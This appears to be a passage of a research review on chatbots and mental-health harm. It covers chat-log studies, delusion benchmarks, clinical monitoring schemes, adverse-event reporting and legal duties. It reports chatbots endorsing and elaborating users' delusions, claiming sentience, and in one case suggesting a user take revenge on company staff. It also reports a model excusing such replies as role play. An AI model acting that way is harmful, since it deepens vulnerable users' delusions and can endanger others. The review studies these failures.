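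The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 kinds of message, or codes, with 18 for the chatbot and 10 for the user. Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, though some codes needed 9.

To check this, human raters read 20 messages for each code without seeing the model's answers. Overall agreement between the model and the majority of raters was moderate (a kappa of 0.566), but it varied widely between codes:

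| What the message does | Share of that side's messages | Test messages the model flagged that raters also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is therefore fairly trustworthy. The figure for grand significance is not, and the human raters didn't agree much with one another on that category either. Among the 280 randomly selected test messages, the model found 49 matches and the raters found 25, so many of the percentages are probably too high. The paper's figures also conflict in places. For example, the share of chatbot messages that showed sycophancy is more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

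Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were followed by stretches of conversation more than twice as long as average. Moore and colleagues think such messages may keep people talking. People who would have talked for longer anyway may also have been more likely to develop romantic feelings.

The study had no ordinary conversations for comparison, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, so it can't show how common these exchanges are or whether chatbots flatter deluded users more than they flatter other users. But some exchanges are alarming however common they are. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

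### The 185 reports

The September 2026 study, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, covers more people in less detail. It uses reports that the Human Line Project collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

Descriptions consistent with delusions appeared in 102 reports (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 included the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The true share could be higher, because the form didn't ask about validation and people may not have mentioned it, or lower, because nobody checked the conversations. The raters agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions (kappa = 0.52), which is unsurprising given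 that a report may be a few sentences written months later.

The reports give some support to both accounts of which comes first, the illness or the chatbot use. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6% mentioned a psychotic disorder. The raters thought 45% described the start of a new mental illness, but their agreement on this was poor (0.35). Even a new illness might have started before the person began using the chatbot.

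In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with these changes causing harm. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the reporting form opened in August 2025, so it was bound to attract people with recent experiences.

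Only 18% of the reports gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot. Companionship, creative work and leisure were slightly more common. As with dependence, checking only people who discuss their feelings would probably miss most cases.

### Tests of models in 2025 and 2026

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, one of the first tests of whether chatbots confirm delusions. A clinician wrote 16 conversations with 12 user messages each. The user begins by sounding lonely or curious, develops an odd idea, becomes sure of it and finally wants to act on it. The conversations come in pairs, with the user stating the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one version and hiding them behind requests that sound harmless in the other.

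GPT-4o-mini scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without taking a position, and 2 if it agreed with or elaborated on the delusion. Separate scores covered whether the reply helped with harmful plans and whether it suggested seeking support.

The average score across eight models was 0.91, which Au Yeung and colleagues describe as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. But the replies varied widely. Given the standard deviation of 0.88, about 44% must have challenged the delusion, 35% confirmed it, and the rest taken no position. Claude Sonnet 4 did best (0.26), followed by GPT-5 (0.42). GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst (1.34). As a group, the models did significantly worse when the user only hinted at the delusion, much as the chatbots in *TherapyProbe* missed hints about suicide.

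*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses messages from real users instead of invented ones. It draws on 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people in the earlier study. The tested model answers each user message in turn, but the conversation history contains the original chatbot's replies instead of the model's own. GPT-5.1 judged the replies using 16 of the earlier codes. This design puts every model in the same situation, but it can't show whether a better first reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

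They tested 16 models. The table shows some of the results for two codes, each with its own set of excerpts:

| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
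| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Newer models are often, but not always, better. OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then got much better. Google's Pro model improved, while its cheaper Flash-Lite model went from 47.7% to 61.9%. These companies have since released newer models that the test doesn't cover.

The original replies are a poor baseline for measuring progress. GPT-4o wrote most of them, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers retested it. They had chosen these excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would usually be less extreme. The real app may also have had instructions and memories of earlier conversations that made its replies worse. GPT-4o's retest rate of 36.7% is therefore a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4's 1.2%, and the improvement is still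 very large.

A chatbot that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed them, but it discouraged self-harm less often than any other model. Not every reply in those excerpts needed to mention self-harm, so a perfect model wouldn't score 100%. An OpenAI model judged the replies and another OpenAI model scored best, which is a slight concern, but the judge rated GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, harshly enough to make simple favouritism unlikely.

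When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts about suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer who tests only short conversations will therefore underestimate how often a chatbot fails in this way.

### Five kinds of reply

Psychosis-bench gives the same score to a reply that agrees with a delusion and one that adds to it, and the chat-log study's codes don't separate the two either. A more useful check would distinguish five things a reply can do.

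Suppose the woman who talks to a chatbot every night writes that she hears tapping through the wall at bedtime, and that she is starting to think her neighbours are signalling to her. Here are five possible replies:

| What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | "That sounds unsettling, especially when you're trying to sleep." |
| Explores the belief | "What makes you think it's meant for you? Could it be anything else?" |
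| Endorses the belief | "You're right, they're trying to tell you something." |
| Elaborates on it | "Three taps could mean they know you're home." |
| Helps her act on it | "Tap back three times and write down how they respond." |

The first two are normal in good care. Garcia and colleagues write that acknowledging what a delusion means to a patient, testing it against reality and gently changing the subject can each suit some patients, and they warn only against playing along with the delusion.

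Small changes in wording can move a reply from one row to another. "It must be frightening to feel watched" acknowledges a feeling, but "it must be frightening to be watched" accepts that someone is watching. "What do you think they're trying to tell you?" sounds like exploring, but it assumes there is a message and invites her to invent one. Even good questions could do harm if the chatbot asked them every night, because they would keep her thinking about the wall.

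Helping someone act isn't always wrong either. If the chatbot suggested asking the landlord to check the pipes, it would help her do something about the tapping without agreeing that it was a signal.

### A sample check for delusion reinforcement

The sample check below is untested, like those for dependence and worsening. It uses all of a person's conversations because a belief can develop over hundreds of them.

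Adults who agree to take part name a friend or relative whom a clinician may contact. Every four weeks, a program searches the participants' chatbot conversations for recurring unusual or threatening beliefs. For each belief, a clinician reads all the related messages and the chatbot's replies in order, then answers two questions.

1. **Has the belief grown?** The clinician rates conviction, preoccupation, distress and disruption to daily life from 0 to 4, once for the week when the belief first appeared and once for the latest week. The answer is yes if conviction has risen to at least 3 and any of the other ratings has risen by at least two points.
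2. **Did the chatbot reinforce it?** The answer is yes if the chatbot endorsed the belief, elaborated on it or helped the person act on it on at least two separate days.

| | Belief has grown | Belief hasn't grown |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot reinforced it** | Clinician calls, and the developer reviews the replies | Developer reviews the replies |
| **Chatbot didn't reinforce it** | Clinician calls | No action |

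The developer learns about bad replies even if this user was not harmed. Any plan to hurt oneself or someone else leads to a call the same day.

In the first week, the woman thinks the tapping is probably the pipes, and the chatbot replies with sympathy. In the second, it asks what three taps might mean. In the third, it tells her that she has noticed a real pattern. By the fourth, she is certain, thinks about the tapping for most of the evening and has started sleeping in the kitchen. Her rating for conviction has risen from 1 to 4 and her rating for disruption from 0 to 3. The chatbot reinforced the belief on two days. The answer to both questions is yes, although most reviewers would have passed each reply if they had read it on its own.

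The clinician calls her within two days and might ask how sure she is, from 0 to 100%, how she has been sleeping, and whether anyone else has heard the tapping. It would be a mistake to begin by telling her that she is wrong.

The check can't detect a belief she never types, so every four weeks the clinician also asks the friend whether she has become sure of something that worries them. If the friend says yes, the clinician follows up with a call but doesn't count the answer as a positive result, because friends can be wrong too. The check also depends on her consent, and someone who is becoming suspicious may withdraw it when she most needs help.

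### Beliefs that a check could wrongly flag

Even an accurate program will mostly flag people who aren't deluded, because delusions are rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a growing delusion, and a program catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it will flag 90 with a delusion and 1,998 without one, so only about 4% of its flags will be right. Moore and colleagues say that their codes can't be used to classify conversations as delusional, and they recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for people to read. So in the sample check, a clinician reads the conversations before anyone gets a call.

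The chat-log codes for delusions exclude common religions and astrology. This keeps most believers from being wrongly flagged, but not someone whose religion has 200 members. The codes could also miss a delusion with familiar religious content. In another study from 1999, Peters and colleagues compared members of new religious movements with patients who had delusions. The two groups reported similar numbers of unusual beliefs and held them equally firmly, but the religious group was less distressed and less preoccupied. This is why the sample check requires more than strong conviction. It might still flag a recent convert who thinks about little else, so a clinician would have to judge such cases.

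A novelist may spend months writing with a chatbot as a paranoid narrator, and a check should not flag those conversations. But labelling a conversation as fiction can also excuse replies that reinforce delusions. In *DelusionEval*, the larger Qwen model often justified its replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing. In the chat-log study, one person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A chatbot could reduce this risk by occasionally asking the user whether they are still writing a story.

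Nine of the 19 people in the chat-log study had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel. A clinician usually can't judge a new theory in physics, and a few strange theories turn out to be right. It is easier to judge how the person and the chatbot respond to criticism. Someone who asks the chatbot to find mistakes is doing what scientists do. A chatbot that explains away a failed test or compares the user to Einstein is behaving badly, even if the theory is true.

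Mistakes about complaints of persecution could be the most harmful, because people do get stalked, harassed and spied on. Garcia and colleagues imagine a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after him. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be right for someone a cartel was really chasing, but it could deepen this man's paranoia. The chatbot can't tell from the message which of them is writing. Psychiatrists also mistake true complaints for delusions, which they call the Martha Mitchell effect, after a US attorney general's wife whose true claims about the Watergate scandal were dismissed as delusions.

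A chatbot doesn't always need to know whether a complaint is true to reply well. The woman's neighbours may be tapping on the wall to annoy her, and the chatbot could suggest that she ask a friend to stay one evening and listen. The friend would be a witness if the neighbours are to blame, and would still keep her company if they aren't.

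## 2026: recording adverse events among real users

The sample checks for dependence, worsening symptoms and delusions cover only people who agreed to take part, and most people who come to harm using a chatbot won't have signed up. Drug regulators have long had a similar problem, because rare side effects often appear only after a drug goes on sale. Some researchers now want reporting systems for chatbots modelled on the ones regulators use for drugs.

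### How drug-safety reporting works

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The scheme let doctors report a suspected side effect without proof that the drug had caused it. Patients can now report too, and many countries have similar schemes.

Suppose the man who thinks he has solved a famous problem in physics ends up in a psychiatric hospital, and his doctors treat the chatbot as they would a suspect drug. They would go through four steps:

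1. **A report.** His psychiatrist describes the patient without naming him, the product and what happened. For a drug, she would add the dose and the batch number. For a chatbot, she would need the model version, the hours of use and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.
2. **A severity grade.** Drug regulators distinguish how intense an effect is from how serious its consequences are. A splitting headache is intense but usually not serious. The man's delusion is serious because it put him in hospital.
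3. **A causality judgement.** An assessor asks whether the problem began after the man started using the chatbot, whether it eased when he stopped, whether it came back if he started again, and what else could explain it. The result is a grade such as "probable" or "possible", much like the relatedness rating on the UE-ATR checklist. The man got better in hospital without his phone, but he also got medication and a month of proper sleep, and his brother has bipolar disorder. "Possible" is as far as an assessor could reasonably go.
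4. **A search for patterns.** The regulator compares his report with thousands of others.

One common method for the last step is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of this product's reports that mention the problem) / (share of other products' reports that mention it)

If 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot describe delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all the others, the ratio of the two proportions is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when there are at least three such reports about the chatbot, the ratio is 2 or more, and the difference is statistically significant.

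The ratio is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how many people use each product. But if all chatbots reinforced delusions equally often, they would all have a ratio of about 1, and the regulator would not notice the problem. Publicity can also distort the ratio. After a week of news stories linking one chatbot to delusions, people will report more delusions involving that chatbot, whether or not it is worse than the rest.

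### The proposal for "digital adverse events"

A reporting scheme also needs a rule for what to report. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint from 2026, proposes counting unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated with interaction with digital systems", particularly conversational AI. The outcomes can be cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological. The preprint argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies a cause that the available evidence doesn't support. The term "digital adverse events" also covers emotional dependence, social withdrawal and excessive trust in a chatbot's answers. It is close to Linden's term "unwanted event", except that the person doesn't have to be in treatment.

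The proposal classifies each event on five axes. The man's psychiatrist might fill them in like this:

| Axis | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Phenomenological domain (the kind of problem) | Grandiose delusion |
| Presumed mechanism | Chatbot elaborated on his theory every night |
| Severity | Needed hospital treatment |
| User vulnerability | Brother with bipolar disorder, very little sleep |
| System-level features | Memory of earlier conversations, flattering replies |

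The second axis fits badly with the definition, which includes any event that happened around the time of the chatbot use, whatever the cause. A psychiatrist who enters a mechanism assumes that the chatbot played a part. It would be safer to record what the chatbot wrote and wait to assign a mechanism until someone has compared many cases.

The definition also leaves open how close in time the chatbot use and the problem must be. A loose limit would include many coincidences, because many people who fall ill for other reasons will have talked to a chatbot that month.

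The preprint calls this kind of monitoring "digital psychopathovigilance" and presents both ideas as preliminary. A first test would be whether two clinicians fill in the axes the same way. Raters agreed only moderately on which of the 185 reports the Human Line Project collected described delusions, and mechanisms are harder to judge.

### The UK guidance for trials

Recording adverse events is easier in a trial, because researchers know who is taking part and can contact them. Even so, only 26% of digital mental health trials in one study reported adverse events in their main results paper. The study is cited in *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK. *Adverse events guideline development group*, a page from ARC-EM,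 the research body that funded the new UK guidance, points out that researchers still use guidelines written for drug trials, which may be one reason for the low reporting rate.

Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2026) developed the guidance in *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* by reviewing earlier research and then holding an online workshop in November 2023 with eight academics and five people with lived experience. Twelve researchers, regulators and people with lived experience then responded to a consultation. The team defined consensus as at least 80% agreement, or at least ten of the twelve respondents.

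The guidance covers six areas:

- who oversees the trial
- how researchers define adverse events
- how they monitor them
- how open they are about the process
- what they do about new or unexpected events
- how to improve the quality of reports

Gomez Bergin and colleagues present this as a minimum standard for UK trials, to be used alongside existing guidelines. They submitted the paper in February 2026, and that version had not been peer reviewed. Twenty-five contributions from a workshop and a consultation are enough to produce sensible rules, but not to show that researchers who follow the rules will find more harm. Much of the guidance is also written for trials, and a general assistant has no trial committee or list of participants to phone.

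### What press reports can establish

Many of the best-known cases of serious harm became public through news reports and lawsuits. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for reports in English or French of people whose mental health broke down around the time they were using a chatbot. They found 71 articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026.

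Of the 61 articles with a codable outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The review sometimes calls these 61 "cases", but it found only 36 cases, so the figures must count articles. A suicide that ten outlets covered would count ten times. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. That difference reflects which stories news outlets cover most, so it isn't evidence that chatbots are more dangerous for minors.

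The articles rarely contained the information needed to judge causality. Thirty-four relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical documents. In 38 of the 71, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown. Only four mentioned any alternative explanation. The expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warns that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia. The expert adds that people who seem to become psychotic through AI have often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which is bad for anyone's mental health.

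Press reports can still show that a chatbot gave a particular reply if the user saved the conversation, as Sharon Maxwell did with Tessa. One clear case can be enough reason to fix a product. Reporters can also find kinds of harm that no questionnaire covers.

News reports can't establish a rate of harm, however many cases they add up, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many came to harm without a reporter hearing of it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. It rightly adds that these links don't show that the chatbot caused any of them. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so one would expect roughly 80,000 suicides a year among 900 million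 users even if the chatbot had no effect. Seven known cases can't show whether the true number is higher or lower. The conversations are better evidence about the chatbot's part in each death.

Journalists also sometimes misreport studies. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* claims that AI relieved loneliness in only 32 of the 54,000 patients in the Danish health records. Those 32 were the patients whose notes happened to mention any kind of constructive use of AI.

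### Measuring people as well as transcripts

Chatbot companies hold far more conversations than reporters will ever see. But the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and an agitated one can write much the same thing. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone.

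They therefore want researchers to question people after short conversations about four things:

- how certain they feel
- whether they would consider evidence against their belief
- how agitated or keyed up they are
- how strongly they want to carry on talking

Researchers would also find out how each person slept that night and what they did afterwards.

Suppose two women each spend 20 minutes telling a chatbot about tapping in the wall, and their transcripts are almost identical. Before the conversation, both are 60% sure that the tapping is a signal. Afterwards, one is 40% sure and goes to bed, while the other is 90% sure and stays up listening until 4 a.m. A reviewer with only the transcripts would give both conversations the same score.

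For harm that develops over months, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians submit brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records, which show hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues hope this will "move the debate from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

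Clinicians' reports can't provide a denominator on their own, because they start with people who are already ill. Suppose 200 patients donate transcripts, and the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 120 of the cases. To interpret that, researchers would need to know how often chatbots endorse similar beliefs held by users who stay well. They would have to recruit many ordinary users before anything went wrong. If one user in 1,000 has a serious breakdown each year, a study of 5,000 people would record about five a year.

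Volunteers could be useful sooner in experiments. Morrin and colleagues suggest comparing chatbots that agree with users more or less readily, or that end worrying conversations in different ways. They liken an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Research on therapy and crisis lines suggests that sudden endings can do harm, but Morrin and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

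### Privacy, consent and the case for monitoring

Linked transcripts and health records would be among the most private kinds of data. The woman's conversations mention her friend, her neighbours and her employer, none of whom agreed to be in a study. Deleting names would only partly protect her, because a colleague could probably recognise her from her rota, her lost hours and the noise in the wall. Morrin and colleagues recommend using as little data as possible, storing identifiers separately and letting researchers work only in secure systems with strict access controls.

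Consent is hardest to obtain from the people the study most needs. Patients in a manic episode may readily donate everything they have ever typed and be horrified when they recover. Researchers could ask donors again once they are well and delete the data of anyone who has changed their mind. Patients who think people are spying on them will probably refuse, and the request itself may frighten them. Researchers can't do much about these refusals, so the results will leave out the most suspicious patients.

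Transcripts are still worth monitoring. A program can read them the same day, including those of people who would never fill in a questionnaire. A company can also find and correct replies that endorse delusions without deciding whether any particular user is deluded. If someone types that they plan to kill themselves tonight, the company should not ignore the message, even though other people in danger type nothing about it.

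The main drawback is that people may stop confiding in the chatbot if they think a stranger will read what they write. Those who keep their chatbot use secret may have nowhere else to talk about their problems.

### How many flags would be right

A program that looks for something as rare as delusions will raise mostly false alarms, and how many depends on how rare the problem is. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

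Suppose 0.07% of users really do show such a sign of psychosis or mania. A program catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users:

- 700 people show the sign. The program flags 630 of them and misses 70.
- 999,300 people don't. The program flags 1% of them by mistake, which is 9,993 people.
- It flags 10,623 people in total, and 630 / 10,623 is 5.9%.

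So about one flag in 17 is right. Catching all 700 people would raise the share only to 6.5%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,993 | 10,623 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,629 | 38.7% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 730 | 86.3% |

To establish the specificity in the bottom row, a developer would need to test the program on about 30,000 unaffected users with no false alarms. This follows from the same reasoning that gives 3/n for a trial with no serious events.

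A high score on a small, balanced test is much weaker evidence. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports a specificity of 1.000 and a sensitivity of 0.980 for a method of identifying conversations about mental health. Its other figures imply that about half of the test conversations were about mental health. Recognising a topic is also easier than recognising psychosis.

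Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected people each week and its mistakes were independent, 41% of them would get at least one false flag in a year (1 − 0.99^52). In practice, the mistakes would probably keep involving the same people, such as novelists and members of small religions, so fewer people would be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged all the time.

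OpenAI calls its 0.07% an initial estimate that may change materially. It isn't a count of ill people, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The true figure could also be higher, since some people in a crisis never mention it. The program in the example would have flagged about 1.06% of users, 15 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI can't have used that program unless it corrected its estimate for false alarms.

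OpenAI's later benchmark doesn't update these estimates, because its conversations are invented and, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes, its mix of topics doesn't match how often each comes up in ChatGPT. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) does say that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, so an unchanged 0.07% would mean over 700,000 people.

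Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto ran a program over about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in one in 1,300, or 0.077%, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*. Although this figure looks similar, it is a share of conversations rather than people, and it concerns what the exchange might do to a user's beliefs rather than whether the user seemed ill. The researchers measured potential harm and didn't confirm that any had occurred, so Futurism's headline overstates the finding. They also found that users rated such conversations higher than others, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction.

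### What a flag could justify

If only one flag in 17 is correct, a company should respond in ways that won't hurt the 16 people flagged by mistake. The chatbot could ask how the person has been sleeping, stop elaborating on an unusual idea, or mention a helpline. OpenAI says it already moves sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. A novelist flagged by mistake might find any of these responses irritating, but they wouldn't do much harm.

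A flag alone can't justify suspending an account, phoning relatives or sending the police. A police visit could terrify someone who already believes people are after him, and most visits would go to people who aren't in that state.

A trained person could read each flagged conversation first, but at five minutes each, the 10,623 flags per million users would take 885 hours, or a week's work for about 22 people. A billion users would require about 22,000 people. A company would have to improve the program's specificity or have staff read only the most worrying conversations. If a reader confirms the problem and the user agreed beforehand to be contacted, a call from a clinician is reasonable.

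A message describing an explicit suicide plan, with a time and a method, is much stronger evidence of risk than a statistical flag. It warrants an immediate response, even if a few such messages turn out to be fiction.

### Who has to report what

As of December 2026, the main duties to report harm depend on whether a product is a medical device. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that in the UK, medical devices can include products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition.

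| Who | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of medical devices in Great Britain | Serious incidents, to the MHRA | Duty, under stronger rules since 16 June 2025 |
| Makers of medical devices in the US | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Duty |
| Hospitals and similar facilities in the US | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to | Duty |
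| Health services in Great Britain | Suspected incidents, to the MHRA | Advised, not legally required |
| Patients and the public in both countries | Suspected harm from a device | Voluntary |
| Operators of companion chatbots in California | Crisis referrals and safety protocols, every year | Duty from 1 July 2027 |

The MHRA now includes examples from digital mental health in its guidance to manufacturers, and warns that a therapy chatbot might give dangerous responses, "such as enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". So if the man's physics delusion had grown while he was using a chatbot sold as treatment, its maker might well have had to report his hospital stay. These rules would not have applied to the maker of a general assistant that made no medical claims, even if it had given him the same replies.

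US medical device law has the same gap. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to it, but a general assistant usually doesn't legally count as a device. An FDA advisory committee, whose advice isn't binding, discussed mental health devices built on generative AI in November 2025, including how to monitor them after release.

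California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers some products that device law does not. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whether or not they make medical claims. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and publish its details. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

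Under the law as signed, operators must report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This number will be hard to interpret as a measure of harm, because it will rise if more people are suicidal, but also if the chatbot gains users or its program raises more false alarms. An operator that ignored most suicidal messages would report a low number. The reports must leave out personal information, so the state can't find out what happened to anyone after a referral. The reports also don't have to cover dependence, depression or delusions.

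Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Unlike California, it does not require an annual report.

Other British measures are still plans or advice. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* says a standard for clinical studies of these products will appear in early 2027. The MHRA (2026) also plans an "AI airlock", in which companies can work with the regulator to test ways of managing AI risks. Meanwhile, it has changed the Yellow Card website to make clearer that people can report problems with digital mental health products there.

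### What companies publish voluntarily

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the gap in knowledge on deliberate secrecy by the big technology companies. The information they do publish is mostly about how their models behave and how long people use them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test results on emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's later benchmark has 1,215 conversations with scoring criteria written by psychologists and psychiatrists, but Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the judge and published the scores.

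Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest if companies cooperate. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in over 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. To make these users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people talk to their chatbots. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and role play about suicide. The evaluation is more independent than OpenAI's, but neither measures replies to real users.

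OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, covers real users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of the teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random sample of long conversations.

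On the same day, the charity Common Sense Media reported that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when the charity's test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends to real parents, how long they take, and how many the parents thought were justified.
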